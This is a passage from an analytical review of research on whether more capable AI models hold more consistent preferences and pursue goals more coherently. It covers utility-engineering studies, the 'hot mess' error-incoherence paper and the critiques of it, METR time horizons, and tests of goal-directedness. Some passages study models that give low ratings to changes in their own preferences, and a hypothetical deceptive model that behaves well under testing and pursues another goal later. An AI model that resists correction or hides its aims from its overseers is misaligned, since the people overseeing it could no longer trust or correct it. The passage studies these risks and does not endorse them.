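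The subject matter also differs. The 500 outcomes include many pairs that almost anyone would rank the same way, and cycles are unlikely when one option is strongly preferred to another. The choices between the 50 people in the moral dilemmas are much closer, so conflicting considerations are more likely to change the answer.

### Comparing models and watching one change

The trend in *Utility Engineering* towards greater consistency in stronger models comes from comparing models that also differ in their training data and post-training. We would expect this trend if coherence pressure acted on the models, but greater knowledge could also produce it. Qwen 3.6 35B ranks cities by population with almost perfect consistency, presumably because it knows how large they are. A model that has learned more about how people judge poverty, asteroids and kayaks could likewise become more consistent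 about them, without ever having lost anything through inconsistency.

Another finding by Mazeika and colleagues supports this explanation. The utilities of more capable models were both more consistent and more alike, even when different companies had made the models. Removing inconsistencies wouldn't by itself make models agree, as the example of the two ball collectors showed. The researchers suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text.

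Two of the studies changed the preferences of a single model. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. Its score on the free-choice test fell from 37% to 30%. Buchanan and Foster used similar training to give the same model a chosen attitude to risk. In both cases the researchers decided what the model should prefer, so the experiments are evidence of how easily training can install preferences, but they don't test whether a model would revise its preferences by itself.

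Omohundro predicted that systems will protect their goals from change, and Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of this. They asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of their stronger preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't mean the models resist being changed, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a further reason not to assume that a model would act on a low rating.

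A more direct test would charge models for inconsistency. Suppose the imaginary model with two rankings pays a cent whenever it accepts a swap between A and C. Holding A, it accepts C 40% of the time, and holding C, it accepts A 60% of the time. In the long run it holds A 60% of the time, so it pays an average of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 cents per offer. People who lost money through such trades soon changed their answers. The models in these experiments had no opportunity to do so, because no one charged them for their inconsistencies, and in the studies of prices and portfolios, each question went to a model with no record of its earlier answers.

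## Whether more capable models act more consistently

A model could have no cycles in its preferences among 500 outcomes and still act erratically when given a task. Several researchers have therefore examined whether more capable systems act more as if they had a consistent aim. The results seem to conflict. Language models' mistakes become more random as tasks get longer, yet AI agents are succeeding at longer and longer tasks.

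### Sixty entities, ranked twice

In a blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. Coherence here roughly means acting on one consistent set of goals, whether or not the agent satisfies the four axioms. Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six sorted them by coherence. None of them knew the theory.

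The smarter the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. This was true for each of the three categories: living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed so widely that Sohl-Dickstein suspected they had understood the question differently, and he called the survey a pilot.

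The wording makes that likely, because it covered both how well a single utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. A thermostat does well on both counts because it does so little. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree never pulls the lever, however dry it gets, but it still seems more coherent than a rat because a simpler description covers everything it does. A rat that learned to pull the lever would nevertheless be more goal-directed than the tree, since it would be getting water in an unfamiliar situation.

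The same commenter thought that the result for organisations came from how the organisations were chosen. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, each is scored from 1 to 10, and people only remember organisations whose scores add up to at least 12. A remembered organisation with an intelligence of 3 must then have a coherence of 9 or 10, while one with an intelligence of 10 can have a coherence of 2. The two scores will therefore be negatively related among the organisations people remember.

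Sohl-Dickstein concluded that we should worry less about a superhuman AI pursuing the wrong goal. One reply parodied this with an amoeba that feels safe from humans because they are much less coherent than amoebas, even though people kill amoebas with bleach, usually without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated the problem, suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 50%, effective capability still rises from 9 to 50. So even if the raters were right, smarter systems could be getting much better at achieving their goals.

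### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to replace these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The two parts add up as

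error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model answers A in 15 of 30 attempts and B in the other 15, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The squared distance from this average to the correct answer is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is the bias². Each answer also lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5 and makes up half of the error.

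| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| A 15 times, B, C and D 5 times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The model in the last row makes the fewest mistakes and has the highest error-incoherence. Whenever a model's answers to a question are split between the right answer and a single wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of attempts it gets right. The paper's main measure defines distance differently, but the researchers found similar patterns with this measure.

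### Longer reasoning

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best models. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and a harder science exam called GPQA), 500 software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and recorded which of the software's automatic tests each attempted repair passed.

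On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about disconnection almost every time.

One reader called this trivially obvious, because models reason longer about harder questions and everyone makes more slips on those, whereas nobody would expect a consistent wrong aim to become more common with difficulty. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer one.

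This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A long chain of plausible steps may be able to reach more of the options than a short one, in which case the scatter would come from the question rather than the model. The researchers also found that allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the scatter, we would expect error-incoherence to rise.

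Scatter is also fairly easy to reduce when a task can be repeated. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging divides the variance by the size of the group and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model in the third row of the table, groups of four would reduce the variance from 0.67 to 0.17, and error-incoherence from 67% to 33%. Averaging doesn't help when an agent has already taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

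The result on length is the paper's most reliable one. It suggests that when these models fail at long tasks, their failures usually don't serve a common purpose. That is evidence against a hidden goal that regularly interferes with their work, though not against a goal that affects their behavior only in situations outside the tests.

### Larger models

The claim that coherence grows with capability is more directly about model size, and here the results are mixed.

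| Models and task | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | About the same or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Slightly higher |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | No upward trend |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher |

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's abstract singled out the settings in which larger models did worse. In most of the comparisons, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. Even for Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the tiny networks imitating an optimiser, showed a clear increase. But the survey recorded opinions, and the networks were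 not language models doing ordinary tasks. For those models, RobertM's reading seems to fit the data better.

The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions isn't straightforward evidence of growing coherence either. The calculation assumes the answer key is perfect. If the key has the wrong answer to a question, a perfect model will be marked wrong every time, which counts as bias. As models improve, such questions could account for a larger share of the remaining errors, and error-incoherence would then fall without any change in how the models pursue goals.

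### Missing a target

The networks in the last row of the table learned to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley by taking small steps downhill. The height of the valley at a point x is

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the valley much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers generated 20,000 example descents in four dimensions and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step. Each network then made its own descents from 4,096 starting points.

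Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. In one dimension, a small network might finish 3 units to the right of the bottom from one starting point and 5 from another. Its bias² is 16 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 6%. A larger network that finishes 0.5 units to the left and 0.7 to the right has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.36, so its error-incoherence is 97%. The larger network has less bias and less variance, and it finishes closer to the bottom from both starting points, even though its error-incoherence is higher. The networks always took the same step from the same place, so the variance came from the different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeating one task.

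Hägele and colleagues inferred that networks learn the right objective before they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably. RobertM answered that the small networks failed to get down the valley because they lacked the ability, not because they had a different objective. Similarly, a beginner whose darts all land too low is not aiming at the floor. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, still thought the result was some evidence that networks learn the right target first. The evidence can't be strong, because the training examples contained only one target. In Brown and Young's mazes, many agents trained on one object and then another consistently preferred features of the first.

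### A nearly perfect model

RobertM's strongest example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is almost 100%, but it rarely makes mistakes. RobertM asked why this should reassure anyone about what the model might pursue.

The researcher answered that this would be much better than the reverse. If such a model did pursue a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would vary between copies and over time. Johnston argued more fully that a system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, because it can identify what serves that objective and has no reason to do anything else. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is confused rather than skilfully pursuing another objective.

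This reasoning is sound for failures that the tests capture, but RobertM's concern was a model that behaves well during testing in order to do something else later. If such a model answers every test question correctly except for occasional slips, its measured errors are all variance. The researcher pointed out that a deceptive model's harmful actions would count as bias, since they would consistently lead to the wrong outcome. That is true only once somebody observes them. Johnston himself thought the paper gave only "extremely weak evidence" for expecting confusion rather than scheming from AI far more capable than today's, which seems about right.

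Another commenter pointed out that good players of many games randomize their moves on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, but a measure that counts only one move as correct would treat this as a fault.

In a separate reply, one of the researchers accepted that the name "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The measure doesn't capture how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt have anything in common. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in much of its text. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the revised abstract says that "their failures" do. The revised abstract still describes larger models as more incoherent in several settings and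 predicts that AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The team's revised blog post is more cautious, and reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

### Whether optimisers are too rare to expect

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect scattered behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise some fixed quantity have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one of them.

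RobertM answered with a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Developers use a training process that steers towards whatever they reward, rather than picking systems at random, and this process has already produced models that write good English. The researcher agreed, and said the intended point was that almost every useful property takes work, and that reliably pursuing a goal is just one of them.

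With that concession, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect incoherent systems, since companies are doing the work needed to make systems coherent. The remaining question is whether training produces reliable pursuit of goals before it produces the right goals. We can't settle this by pointing out that coherent systems are rare, because systems that optimise the intended goal are only a small part of all the systems that optimise something. If rarity were a good guide, we would have even less reason to expect systems that optimise the intended goal.

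A second theoretical reason was that variance builds up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it. But consistent errors also build up, and can do so faster. If each step adds a drift of 0.01 in one direction and random noise with a variance of 1, then after n steps the bias² is (0.01n)² and the variance is n.

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
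| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

On this simple model, even a slight consistent tendency eventually outweighs the noise. But real agents can partly correct both the tendency and the noise, and an early mistake can put them on an entirely different course. So theory alone doesn't predict that the longest tasks will have the most scattered errors.

### Relative and absolute coherence

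A commenter on RobertM's post thought the two sides meant different things by "coherence". Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well the same parts could work together after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can organise towards an end. The commenter thought Google was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now.

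A start-up where nine of the ten staff work towards the same product has more relative coherence than a company where 600 of 1,000 do (90% against 60%), but the company has far more people working towards a shared goal. Learning can similarly make a person more capable but less coherent in relative terms. Someone who memorises a few theorems from a textbook can solve more problems, but may not see how the theorems relate to the rest of what they know.

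This explains how the survey's raters and their critics could both be right. It also clarifies what follows from Grace's argument about self-revision. An agent that stops working against itself gains relative coherence, and if it keeps the same abilities, it also gets more done. But an agent can get more done without that change if it gains abilities faster than internal conflicts. The danger to other people depends mainly on absolute coherence. Another participant gave the example of an agent that is less coherent than its rival but so much more intelligent that it can still permanently disempower the rival.

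### Tasks that take people hours

The best available evidence on absolute coherence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

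Longer tasks require much greater reliability. If a task has 100 steps and any slip ruins it, an agent needs to get 99.3% of steps right to succeed half the time. With 1,000 steps, it needs 99.93%. To succeed as often at tasks ten times as long, an agent therefore has to make a tenth as many slips per step or get better at noticing and repairing them. Either way, more of its actions serve the task.

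The exact figures are less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would become 28 hours or 5. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore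 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this pattern if training improves reliability mainly where a program can check the result. The pattern also makes a long time horizon on software tasks weak evidence of goal-directedness across varied situations.

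These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because they concern how often models fail, while Hägele and colleagues' findings concern what share of the failures is random. Suppose an old agent fails 50 of 100 long tasks, 20 of them through random slips, and a new agent fails 10, 9 of them through random slips. The random share has risen from 40% to 90%, but the new agent makes fewer than half as many random failures.

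The time horizon also doesn't measure consistency between attempts. One agent might always complete the same half of the 12-hour tasks and never complete the others, while a second completes every 12-hour task half the time. Both have a 12-hour horizon. If we count success as 1 and failure as 0, the first has an error-incoherence of 0% and the second 50%.

The horizon figures are good evidence that newer agents pursue assigned goals more persistently. They don't show that inconsistent agents made themselves more consistent, because developers trained each new model to do better. They also don't show whether a model has any goal beyond the task, since someone else assigns the goal.

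### Measuring goal-directedness itself

A more direct approach is to name a goal and test how well an agent's behaviour fits it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work often does this by comparing the agent's actions with the best possible actions for that goal. For example, if the exit of a maze is 10 moves away, an agent that reaches it in 12 is close to the best possible, while one that takes 200 is probably wandering.

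A single comparison like this can make an agent look less or more goal-directed than it is. An agent may take 200 moves because it can't read the map, rather than because it is aiming elsewhere, a distinction RobertM draws. Or it may take 12 because it learned a fixed sequence of turns. The 2026 study therefore begins with standard tests of ability, then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with more than one goal. If the maze is mirrored and the agent again takes 12 moves, a memorised sequence can't explain its success. If the exit is locked and the agent fetches a key without being told to, it is also pursuing a means to its end. These tests fit the idea of goal-directedness as reliable action across varied situations much better than error-incoherence or a consistent ranking of outcomes does.

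The result still depends on which goal the researcher chooses. Shah's twitching robot would get a perfect score if the goal were to follow its own list of twitches. A researcher can prevent this by fixing a short list of goals before observing the agent, but then an agent pursuing a goal that isn't on the list will look aimless. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) states the sceptical view in its title.

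Looking inside the system might reduce the dependence on the observer. The 2026 study combines its behavioural tests with probing, in which researchers try to read information, such as the exit's position, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may hold it only because the instructions mentioned the exit. To test whether the information guides the agent's actions, researchers would also need to change it and see whether the agent heads somewhere else.
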